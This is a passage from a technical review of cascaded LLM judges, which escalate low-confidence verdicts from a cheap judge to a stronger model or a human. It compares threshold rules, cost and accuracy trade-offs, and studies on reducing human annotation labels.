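| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.93 points more accurate than GPT-6 for 41% of GPT-6's fee, and the pairs it escalated contained 85% of JEV's errors. But these figures, from the bottom row, are for a mixture that is 83% RewardBench. An earlier version of the paper tested the same judges and threshold on 510 pairs, more than half of them from JudgeBench. In that test, the cascade escalated 46% of the pairs, cost 57% of GPT-6's fee and was 0.6 points less accurate than GPT-6. For budgeting, the most useful row is the one closest to the reader's own workload.

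The cascade can beat GPT-6, its fallback, only on pairs it doesn't escalate, because on the others it copies GPT-6's verdict. Among the RewardBench pairs where JEV's verdict stood, JEV was right and GPT-6 wrong 17 more times than the reverse. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 came out ahead by two pairs. The whole gain of 0.93 points is therefore a net 15 pairs out of 1,610. Some of those pairs may have wrong labels, since human auditors who checked a sample of the RewardBench disagreements sided with GPT-6 in most of them. It is safer to say that the cascade is about as accurate as GPT-6 than that it is more accurate.

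Escalation also helped much more on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, escalating 100 pairs produced about 17 more correct verdicts than JEV would have given, compared with three or four more on RewardBench.

Sending a random selection of items to a better judge would also raise accuracy, so Li and colleagues tested whether JEV's confidence helps choose which items to escalate. On their 4,850 benchmark items, JEV alone was right on 88.6% and GPT-6 on 90.0%. Escalating items with a confidence below 0.9 raised accuracy to 90.2%, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost. They chose that threshold after seeing the results, but the comparison with random escalation is still informative.

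The held-out test replayed verdicts that both judges had already given. To measure speed, the team ran the cascade live on 510 of the held-out pairs, and it made the same decision to accept or escalate as in the replay on 98.6% of them. The median response time fell from 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone to 0.27 seconds for the cascade. The 95th percentile fell only from 4.49 to 4.26 seconds, because an escalated pair has to wait for JEV and then for GPT-6.

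### Savings compared with what?

GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 93.0% of the 1,610 held-out pairs right. On the common set of 120 items, their fees were about 50% and 41% of GPT-6's. A team paying for GPT-6 could therefore have gotten much of the cascade's saving by switching to one of these judges without a cascade.

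A cascade still saves money after the switch. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the fallback, the rule again gave 0.9, and the cascade matched Gemini's 93.0% for 42% of Gemini's fee. With GPT-5.4 as the fallback, the cascade scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone for 47% of its fee. The saving relative to the fallback was similar in all three cases because JEV costs almost nothing and the same pairs are escalated each time.

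The choice of first judge matters just as much. After obtaining the main results, Li and colleagues applied the same rule to other cheap judges, with GPT-6 as the fallback.

| First judge | Accepted on RewardBench | Change from GPT-6 | Accepted on JudgeBench | Change from GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75.2% | +1.3 points | 35.2% | −0.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | −0.1 | 8.1% | −0.7 |
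| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.8% | +0.3 | 19.6% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | +0.5 | 79.6% | −4.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.8% | +1.2 | 63.3% | −7.4 |

GPT-4.1 mini's confidence scores don't separate its errors from its correct judgments well, so the rule lets it decide few pairs on its own. Its cascade was accurate but cost 98% as much as using GPT-6 alone on JudgeBench. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS decided far more pairs themselves, but lost much more accuracy than the two points the rule was supposed to allow. All five looked fine on RewardBench, so a team that tested only there would have missed these problems.

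JEV may not keep this advantage for long. Many open-weight models now offer the same kind of interface. Li and colleagues tested 21 of them as stand-alone judges, though none has yet been put through the cascade test. Six were within sampling error of JEV's accuracy, and six ranked their errors better than JEV did.

### Choosing a threshold from about 100 labels

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the rule failed even with JEV as the first judge. The same 96 pairs gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade then escalated only 28.5% of the JudgeBench pairs. It got 13 fewer of the 270 right than GPT-5.6 alone, a loss of 4.81 percentage points. On RewardBench it got 11 more right, so the average over all 1,610 pairs was just 0.12 points below GPT-5.6, which hides the loss on JudgeBench. The 32 JudgeBench pairs in the selection set were too few to reveal the problem, and the 64 RewardBench pairs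 had more influence on the threshold.

The rule that failed is called the point rule. For each labelled pair, let d be +1 if the cascade is right and the fallback wrong, −1 if the cascade is wrong and the fallback right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the cascade's gain or loss in accuracy. The point rule accepts a threshold if

average of d ≥ −0.02

which allows a loss of two points with no margin for chance. Li and colleagues recommend a stricter version, the lower-bound rule, which accepts a threshold if

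average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled pairs. The subtracted term covers the possibility that these particular pairs flatter the cascade. In both versions the user takes the most permissive threshold that passes, and escalates everything if none does.

In one case from their data, with 100 labelled pairs and a threshold of 0.9, the cascade got two pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right, and got none right that GPT-6 got wrong. The average of d is −0.02, so the point rule accepts the threshold. The standard deviation is 0.141, which makes the lower bound −0.02 − 0.023 = −0.043. The lower-bound rule therefore rejects 0.9 and moves up to 0.95, where the cascade got no pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right.

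With 100 labels, the lower-bound rule is stricter than a two-point tolerance suggests. One lost pair with no offsetting gain gives a bound of −0.026, which fails. The user would need at least 133 labels to pass with one such loss.

In another respect the rule is too lenient. If the cascade and the fallback are equally right on every labelled pair, s is zero and the bound is zero, however few pairs there are. But a cascade that loses 3% of all pairs has a 5% chance of losing none in a sample of 100, so the rule's "95%" is only approximate at that sample size. The user would need 149 labelled pairs without a loss to rule out a two-point loss with 95% confidence by the exact binomial bound.

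Choosing a cascade's threshold on a sample of preference pairs seems to work reasonably well. Li and colleagues drew a random selection set from their 1,850 pairs, used it to choose a threshold with GPT-6 as the fallback, and tested that threshold on the remaining pairs. They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting. The table gives the share of draws in which the cascade scored more than two points below GPT-6.

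| Rule | 48 labels | 96 labels | 192 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 39.7% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Point rule, a threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Lower-bound rule, one threshold | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Lower-bound rule, a threshold per benchmark | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The point rule with one threshold fails in about half the draws, much like the uncorrected threshold in Jung and colleagues' replays, and it does slightly worse with more labels. Most of the labelled pairs come from RewardBench, where a permissive threshold is harmless, so on average the rule loses the full two points it allows, and the loss occurs on JudgeBench. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark fixes most of this problem.

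With 96 labels, the median fee was 9% of GPT-6's under the point rule with one threshold, and 34% under the more cautious lower-bound rule with separate thresholds. All of the draws came from one pool of benchmark pairs, so the failure rates are too optimistic for a workload that changes over time.

Unlike the guarantees for accepted verdicts, these rules limit how much accuracy the user loses by not sending everything to the fallback. If GPT-6 is the fallback and is wrong on 12% of a workload, a cascade can satisfy such a rule and be wrong on 14%.

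### A live test on pairs that JEV finds hard

Every result so far comes from benchmarks that Li and colleagues had already analysed. For a cleaner test, they wrote down the full procedure in advance and applied it to two new sets, which they chose because JEV is weak on such material. The first was 500 pairs from the part of PPE with checkable answers, covering science and general knowledge, mathematics, code and formatting instructions. The second was 270 JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose a threshold by the lower-bound rule, then ran the cascade live on the rest.

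| Held-out pairs | Threshold | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee, as share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 0.99 | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |
| Both (570) | | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both sets and cost a quarter less. The exact match was partly luck, because on PPE the cascade got two more pairs right than GPT-6 on general knowledge but one fewer each on mathematics and formatting. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points. On the JudgeBench pairs, a match was nearly automatic because GPT-6 decided nine out of ten of them in the cascade.

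The test does establish that the procedure detected how weak JEV was on these pairs and escalated accordingly. If anything, it escalated too much. The point rule would have picked a threshold of 0.9 for both sets, which would have cost 62% of GPT-6's fee and lost half a point overall, within the tolerance of two. But the user can't know this beforehand, and the GPT-5.6 case shows what can happen when the point rule picks the wrong threshold.

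The saving may not be worth the trouble. The cascade cost $12.50 per 1,000 pairs, about $4 less than the $16.60 for GPT-6 alone, and was barely faster, with a median response time of 1.87 seconds against 1.91. In the test, the correct labels came from the benchmarks' automatic checks. If a team instead had to pay people $1 for each of the 200 labels (an invented price), it would need to judge almost 50,000 pairs before the cascade recovered that expense. The case for a cascade is much stronger on material like RewardBench, where JEV can settle three quarters of the pairs.

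In the same test, JEV's confidence was nearly useless on pairs where the right choice depends on explicit formatting instructions, with an AUROC of only 0.57. The threshold of 0.95 limited the damage to one pair in 80, but only by escalating 86% of these pairs.

### Errors that both judges make

Suppose both judges get an item wrong. If the first judge is confident, the wrong verdict stands. If it is unsure, the stronger judge replaces it with another wrong verdict. The cascade is wrong in either case, and so is the stronger judge on its own. This is why errors that the two judges share drop out of the comparison between them:

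cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = P(kept, first right, fallback wrong) − P(kept, first wrong, fallback right)

A cascade keeps the first judge's verdict when that judge is confident enough. It can beat its fallback only if some kept verdicts are right where the fallback would be wrong. To match the fallback, it only has to keep few verdicts that are wrong where the fallback would be right. The elaborate wrong answers in RM-Bench make such errors more common because they mislead JEV far more than GPT-6. On those pairs, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have been one point less accurate than GPT-6.

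The first judge's confidence is an incomplete guide to what to escalate, because it estimates only that judge's own chance of being right, not how likely the stronger judge is to do better. On Li and colleagues' 4,850 items, the first judge, JEV, and the stronger one, GPT-6, mostly struggled with the same ones. Where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, JEV was right 55% of the time and GPT-6 only 70%. Where JEV's confidence was 1, the judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items, so escalating JEV's about 50 errors there would have corrected almost none of them.

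Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much more overlap than this on a different kind of task. They had JEV and three fast, low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) make 5,003 judgments from scoring guides. Each judgment applied one criterion to one text, such as whether a chemistry answer makes a required point, or how good the grammar of a learner's essay is on a five-level scale. Most of the reference labels came from human raters.

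They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven test sets that use graded scales, 84 in total, and looked at how the other three judges answered. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) exactly matched JEV's wrong answer. To see how much of this was coincidence, they measured how often each judge gives that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. From those rates, they would expect only 50% of the verdicts to match.

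Rao and Callison-Burch then replayed cascades from JEV to each of these judges. They used half of the texts to choose the threshold and the fallback, tested the cascade on the other half, and compared the result with the best single judge for that test set. The largest average gain was 1.5 points, and on six of the nine sets the cascade was worse than the best single judge. Even when they picked the threshold on the test data, which no real user could do, the gain was at most 2.0 points. Letting the fallbacks reason longer, or read the whole scoring guide at once, raised that limit only to 2.7 points.

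JEV's confidence was weak but usable, ranking errors better than chance on six of the seven graded sets, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.70. The main obstacle was that the fallbacks had little to add. In the best cascade on each graded set, JEV was right and the fallback wrong on at most 14 kept judgments.

More expensive fallbacks didn't help much either. With each company's next model up as the fallback, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price level by more than 1.7 points. The study didn't include a top model such as GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether one would help more.

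Decider, a similar judge from Perplexity with open weights, had the same problem as JEV. The other judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. Cascades that began with Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, which left less for a fallback to improve.

A cascade starting with JEV matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. It did so on only four of the nine when the language models read the whole scoring guide at once, which makes them cheaper to begin with.

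In both studies, a cascade from JEV mainly provides the stronger judge's accuracy for less money. The studies differ in how much better the stronger judge is than JEV. Most JudgeBench questions have an answer that a model can work out, so a judge that reasons can correct one that doesn't. A human rating of an essay's grammar also depends on how strict the raters were, and a judge can't learn that it is marking too harshly by reasoning more. Human raters put 36% of the essay ratings in the top two levels, while JEV and the three language models each put at most about 4% there.

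Some of the shared errors may not be real mistakes. Among texts that several people had rated, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on ones where the raters disagreed. On those texts, the models may be agreeing with each other and with the minority of raters.

A team can check for this problem before building a cascade. Choosing a threshold already requires running both judges on labelled items, and the team can use the same results to count how often each judge is right where the other is wrong. If the stronger judge rarely corrects the cheap one, the team may not need the stronger judge.

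Li and colleagues list a cascade that ends with a human reviewer among the designs they haven't tested. Adding a reviewer would not by itself solve the problem of shared errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the language models repeated JEV's errors most often when JEV was most confident, and a cascade accepts those verdicts without escalating them. The reviewer would see them only if the team also checked a random sample of accepted verdicts.

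## Studies of how many human labels are saved

The number of labels a team has to buy from people depends on what it wants them for. It may have one of three goals:

- It wants to rely on the verdicts it accepts, so it limits the accepted-set error. The thresholds in the earlier sections do this.
- It wants a labelled dataset with few mistakes, so it limits the dataset error, the share of wrong labels among all items, including those that people labelled.
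- It wants an accurate average, such as how often one model beats another. Individual labels can be wrong as long as the average is right.

Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 200 wrong. Suppose also that the team keeps the judge's most confident verdicts and people label the rest without mistakes.

| Verdicts kept | Wrong among them | Accepted-set error | Dataset error |
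|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 41 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 700 | 65 | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If the team allows a 5% error rate among the verdicts it accepts from the judge, it can keep 500 verdicts, and people label the other 500 pairs. If it allows a 5% error rate across the whole dataset, it can keep about 640, and people label the other 360. It can keep more in the second case because the human labels count as correct, which lowers the overall error rate.

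Estimating the average takes even fewer labels. If the win rate is near 50%, a random sample of 278 human labels estimates it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, without any judge. In a pool of a million pairs, about 384 labels would be enough, while either of the other goals would still require hundreds of thousands.

### Buying labels until the dataset is good enough

In practice, the team doesn't know where the judge's errors are. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, solve this for the dataset goal. The model first labels every item and attaches an uncertainty U. People then label a random sample of the same items. For each cut-off u, the sample gives an upper bound on

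L(u) = (1/n) × (number of items with U ≤ u that the model labels wrongly)

where n is the size of the whole dataset. The method goes from the most certain items to the least certain and stops where the bound first exceeds the target. People label every item from that point on.

Like Jung and colleagues' search, the method stops at the first failure. With a 95% bound, it therefore misses the target in at most 5% of samples, no matter how many cut-offs it checks.

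The guarantee covers only the dataset at hand, but it doesn't require future items to resemble past ones, since the sample comes from that dataset. It assumes that the human labels are right.

Suppose the team in the example draws 200 of its 1,000 pairs at random, with replacement, and wants at most 5% dataset error with 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound then allows up to four errors below the cut-off in the sample. In a typical sample, the fifth error appears around the 500th pair, so the method stops there. People label the 500 less certain pairs and about 90 sampled pairs from the more certain half, for a total of 590 human labels, compared with 360 if the team had known where the errors were. The finished dataset has about 21 wrong labels, or 2.1%, well below the target.

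Most of this overhead disappears in a larger dataset. With 100,000 pairs, the same pattern of errors and a sample of 2,000, the method would save about 59% of the labels instead of 41%.

### Savings on real datasets

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets labelled by GPT-4o and two sets of photographs labelled by an image classifier. They set a target of 5% dataset error and ran each test 1,000 times. The "random choice" comparison, added here for scale, keeps the model's labels on a random selection of items, with the number chosen so that the expected dataset error is 5%. This requires knowing the model's error rate exactly.

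| Dataset | Model's error alone | Model labels kept | Kept by random choice | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 86% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% | 72% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 82% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 40% |
| ImageNet v2 photographs | 35.3% | 39.1% | 14.2% | 61% |

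The error target was met on all five datasets, but the label savings on the text tasks were small. Random choice has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it needs no sampled labels and no margin for chance. Even so, on political bias and misinformation, the sampled labels and the margin cancelled out the entire benefit of using GPT-4o's stated confidence. The classifier made about as many errors on ImageNet as GPT-4o did on misinformation, but it saved over three times as many labels because its confidence was much better at separating errors from correct answers. A current model would probably save more labels on the text tasks than GPT-4o, which is old.

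The dataset goal guarantees little about the accuracy of the model's own labels. For political bias, for example, the dataset error was at most 4.1% in 95% of runs. All of those errors were in the small part that GPT-4o labelled, so in the worst of these runs between a fifth and a third of its labels were wrong. That may be acceptable for training a classifier on the whole dataset, but not for someone who looks up individual articles.

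Using two models saved many more human labels than tuning one. Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to estimate the chosen label's uncertainty. The router saved 42% of the human labels for political bias, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone and 8% for Claude alone. But training it requires a separate, fully labelled set, so the net saving depends on the size of the dataset being labelled.

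*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower reasoning model between the cheap model and the person, with one cut-off for each step. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, it reports saving 79% at a 5% target. The method of Candès and colleagues saved 71% with the cheap model and 67% with the reasoning model.

These percentages are reductions in tokens, not in human labels. Zeng and colleagues count a human answer as 32,768 generated tokens, the longest output they allow. An 8,000-token answer from a reasoning model therefore counts as a quarter of a human answer, which probably overstates the model's relative cost. The savings also leave out the calibration labels. In the same test, the cascade of Jung and colleagues saved only 43%. At least part of that gap arises because their cascade was designed for a stricter goal, limiting the error among accepted labels.

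*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a method for items that arrive continuously. The method sends randomly chosen cases to experts and controls the long-run error both over the whole stream and over the cases the experts don't review. Its guarantee still holds when the workload changes over time, unlike that of a threshold fixed on an old sample.

### Sampling for an accurate average

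Sending only the least certain items to people suits the goal of building a dataset, but it can bias an average. If the judge's confident verdicts favour one model, researchers can't detect this from the data because nobody has checked those verdicts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists selecting the least certain items among the strategies researchers use to choose what people label.

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) give every item some chance of a human label, with a higher chance where the model is more likely to be wrong. They ask the model for its confidence and train a small predictor on the human labels collected so far to estimate the expected squared error from that confidence. They then make the chance of a human label proportional to the square root of that expected error.

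Each human label then counts 1/π times, to stand for similar items that nobody labelled. For an average, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [λĤ + (ξ/π)(H − λĤ)]

where Ĥ is the model's label, H is the human label, and ξ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not. The number λ sets how much the estimate uses the model's labels, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (use them fully).

Suppose a judge picks a new model as the winner in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the team can afford about 100 human labels. The judge has an expected error of 1% on 800 comparisons and 36% on the other 200. If the chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of the expected error, which is 0.1 or 0.6 here, a doubtful comparison is six times as likely to get one as a confident comparison. Chances of 5% and 30% give, on average, 40 labels on the confident comparisons and 60 on the doubtful ones.

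Among the 40, people change one win to a loss. That correction counts 20 times, so it removes 20 wins. Among the 60, they change 15 wins to losses and 6 losses to wins, a net loss of nine wins. Each correction here counts 3.33 times, so together they remove another 30 wins. With λ at 1, the estimated win rate is (600 − 20 − 30) / 1,000, or 55%. Without the weights, the ten net corrections in 100 labels would remove 100 wins and give 50%, because doubtful comparisons make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

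### What confidence-driven sampling saved

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities from social science, using 500 human labels each time. Two of the quantities, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles, are averages like a win rate. For these, the method's estimates were as precise as estimates from about 650 and 820 randomly sampled human labels without a model, savings of 23% and 39%. The other three quantities measure relationships between wording and labels, and their savings ranged from 23% to 76%. At this sample size, the lowest savings are slightly below the paper's headline figure of at least 25%.

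Most of the saving in human labels on the two averages didn't depend on confidence. When human labels were spread at random and GPT-4o's labels were given full weight, 500 human labels were equivalent to about 603 and 806, respectively. Confidence-driven sampling also used a tuned λ, so even the small remaining gain may not be due to the sampling.

Estimates made without any human labels were unreliable. For left-leaning articles, 90% confidence intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the full-data answer just 2% of the time. On the global warming dataset, GPT-4o's labels gave a relationship in the wrong direction, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more often there than on the other datasets.

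A judge that agrees with people fairly often may still save few human labels. With random sampling and the best λ, the share of labels saved is roughly ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses 5,360 comparisons in which GPT-4-1106-Preview won about 76% of the time. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 68.34% of them. If there are no ties, always choosing GPT-4-1106-Preview would agree with people more often, about 76% of the time.

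Those two percentages limit ρ² to about 0.25, so GPT-5.2's verdicts could save at most a quarter of the labels. If GPT-5.2 picked GPT-4 as often as people did, the saving would be below 2%. Tuning λ matters because setting it to 1 in that case would require 74% more labels than ignoring the judge.

### Is it worth targeting the doubtful items?

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether complicated sampling improves on a simple method. They sorted items into ten bins by the judge's score, had people label a sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged these labels, weighting each bin by its size. The judge's scores affect only which items people label.

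The experiments used eight combinations of judge and target from three preference datasets, with enough labels to cover a quarter of the items. Without the bins, the squared error of the estimate was 7% to 62% higher, so sampling 25% of the items with the bins was about as precise as sampling 26% to 35% at random. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction of the average using the judge's scores could reduce the squared error by only another 1% to 3.5%.

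Assigning more of the human labels to the bins where the judge was unsure had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes from −49.5% to +71.7%. On the preference data, the changes ranged from −7% to +4%.

The worst result came from confident errors. For one system, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, so the rule cut that bin's human labels from 25 to five. But people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, so the bin needed many more labels than it got. Making the scores more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 setups, while moving them towards the middle lowered it in 20. Temperature scaling matters because the number of labels each bin gets depends on the size of the confidence scores, not only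 their order.

The choice of baseline can also make a method look better than it is. An adaptive sampling method beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple bins for only four. A team estimating a win rate should therefore start with the bins, and target items the judge is unsure about only after checking that the judge's confidence reflects where human labels vary.

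Even a very good judge can't replace human labels entirely. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking a person shrinks to zero over time, estimates of win rates can't keep improving at the usual rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval generally loses its guarantee if the team stops collecting labels as soon as the result looks precise enough.

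### Preference data for training

The reported savings are far larger for labels used to train models on human preferences. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching full human labelling with 6% of the human labels on HH-RLHF (about 9,700) and 7% on the TL;DR summaries (about 6,500).

One study uses a second model, instead of the judge's own confidence, to choose which pairs people label. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The study then trains a reward model, which scores single answers, on those labels and applies it to the same pairs. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer much higher than the other answer, the label is probably right. If it scores the preferred answer lower, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably wrong.

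Labels are flipped automatically for the most extreme conflicts, and people label the pairs just above them. The next reward model trains on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated four times to give them more weight. After several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

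| Source of preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labels did clearly better than the same number assigned at random. GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, so checking 6% of them at random corrects only about 1.5% of the labels. The advantage over full human labelling is less certain. With 4,000 test items, it is only about two standard errors on either dataset, and that doesn't account for differences between training runs.

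A much bigger problem is that the "human" answers in every test were altered labels. Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction (25% of labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR). A team starting without labels couldn't do this, because it requires the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to replace. The flipping also makes the task easier, because it removes the labels that are hard for a reward model to predict.

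Xu and colleagues justify the flipping by pointing out that errors in the original human labels tend to fall among the hard pairs that their method sends to people. They expect annotators with fewer pairs to label to make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are wrong, the method collects human labels on the pairs where those labels are least reliable. The 6% to 7% is therefore best read as a result for annotators who make almost no mistakes.

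### The savings side by side

Every study in this table used human labels that had already been collected. The shares of labels saved aren't comparable across goals, because labelling enough items to estimate an average doesn't produce a reliable dataset.

| Study | Goal and target | Human share | Calibration labels | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Accepted verdicts, 85% agreement | 37% | 500 extra | Looked up |
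| Badshah and colleagues (SCOPE), 70B judge on MT-Bench | Accepted verdicts, 10% error | 46% | 1,000 extra | Looked up |
| Candès and colleagues, three text sets | Dataset, 5% error | 72% to 86% | Included | Looked up |
| Candès and colleagues, two photograph sets | Dataset, 5% error | 40% to 61% | Included | Looked up |
| Zeng and colleagues, MATH-500 | Dataset, 5% error | Not given (token cost down 79%) | Extra | Looked up |
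| Gligorić and colleagues, political leaning | Average, 90% interval | 25%, as precise as 33% to 41% at random | Included | Looked up |
| Liu and colleagues, preference sets | Average, fixed budget | 25%, as precise as 26% to 35% at random | None needed | Looked up |
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF and TL;DR | Training data as good as full human labelling | 6% to 7% | A model trained on all human labels | Looked up after 20% to 25% were flipped |

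### Working pipelines

Content moderation is an obvious place to look for escalation in practice, because platforms have a huge volume of posts and paid reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models deciding easy cases and helping human experts with hard ones. But a brief search found no first-hand account from a working pipeline that gives both the share of low-confidence verdicts sent to staff and the resulting error rate.

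The closest evidence compares models with human reviewers and doesn't involve escalation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) scores models and reviewers against labels settled by subject experts in two policy areas. The F1 score it uses combines the share of violations caught with the share of flagged posts that really are violations. A majority vote of three language models came within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one area and 0.6 points in the other. A majority vote of three reviewers beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points. A platform that escalates a post to one person therefore gets another fallible verdict, and may have to pay for three reviews to get a label it can treat as correct.

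## Annotation studies that separate judge doubt from human disagreement

A judge's confidence can be low for two reasons. The judge may be unable to find an answer that competent people would agree on, such as which of two long programs has a bug. Or competent people may disagree, as they might when choosing between a clumsy and a fluent summary of a landlord dispute. A better judge or an expert can settle the first kind of item, but on the second kind, another reviewer only adds a vote that the next reviewer may cancel.

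Suppose 60% of people would prefer the clumsy summary. A single reviewer picks the majority's choice 60% of the time, and a vote among three reviewers picks it 65% of the time. The team would need about 65 reviewers to identify the majority's choice with 95% probability. If 98% of people would prefer the clumsy summary, one reviewer is enough to exceed that probability.

Some failures clearly come from the judge rather than from disagreement among humans. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two locally run judges with nine human annotators, whose ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Where those judges differ greatly from the human ratings, disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to be the reason. Few datasets are this clear, and most have too few votes per item to distinguish the two causes.

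### Abstained items compared with coin flips

Jung and colleagues checked whether their judges abstain on items that divide people. They drew 600 pairs of answers at random from Chatbot Arena and had three to five annotators choose the better answer in each. All 21 annotators had passed a qualification test. With a target of 90% agreement, the average share of annotators who sided with the majority was 0.815 on items where the judges abstained and 0.902 on items they accepted. Abstained and accepted items did not differ significantly in how similar each pair's answers were in length or wording.

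Jung and colleagues conclude that the judges' confidence closely matches human disagreement. But the majority share of 0.815 needs a baseline, because small groups produce high majority shares even when everyone votes at random. Three people choosing between two options can't split more evenly than 2–1, so their expected majority share is 0.75 if each flips a coin.

| Annotators | Possible splits and their probabilities | Expected majority share |
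|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 (25%), 2–1 (75%) | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4–0 (12.5%), 3–1 (50%), 2–2 (37.5%) | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5–0 (6%), 4–1 (31%), 3–2 (63%) | 0.69 |

The observed 0.815 is well above all three. If the abstained items were a mix of items on which people are evenly split and items on which everyone agrees, the unanimous items would have to make up 26% of the total with three annotators per item, or 41% with four or five. If the abstained items were all alike, between 76% and 80% of people would have to prefer the same answer on each. Either way, many abstained items had a clear human answer that a reviewer could have supplied.

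The abstained and accepted items also overlap a great deal in majority share. The standard deviation was about 0.18 among abstained items and 0.16 among accepted ones, roughly twice the gap between the two averages, though some of that spread is noise from having so few votes. In two of the paper's TL;DR examples, the judges abstained on summaries of a post about an ex-boyfriend, where the majority share was 0.75, while Mistral-7B gave a verdict on summaries of a post about a first credit card, where the share was only 0.6.

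### What majority labels and missing ties hide

If Mistral-7B had chosen the other summary of the credit-card post, its verdict would have counted as an error, just as if no annotator had agreed with it.

Majority labels are also unstable. On an item where 60% of people prefer the first answer, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of favoring the second. A judge that always chose the answer most people prefer would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of such items. The label can also change with the population the panel is drawn from. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares annotator populations and reports that they disagree widely on individual items, even where the difference does not show up on a small leaderboard of models.

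Most tests, including Jung and colleagues' comparison of confidence signals, also leave out ties. Auto-J kept them, and GPT-4 agreed with its human labels only 63.2% of the time, compared with about 78% on Chatbot Arena. A judge that always picks a winner is wrong on every tie. Ties would explain the whole gap if they made up about a fifth of Auto-J's pairs and GPT-4 was as accurate on the rest as on Chatbot Arena.

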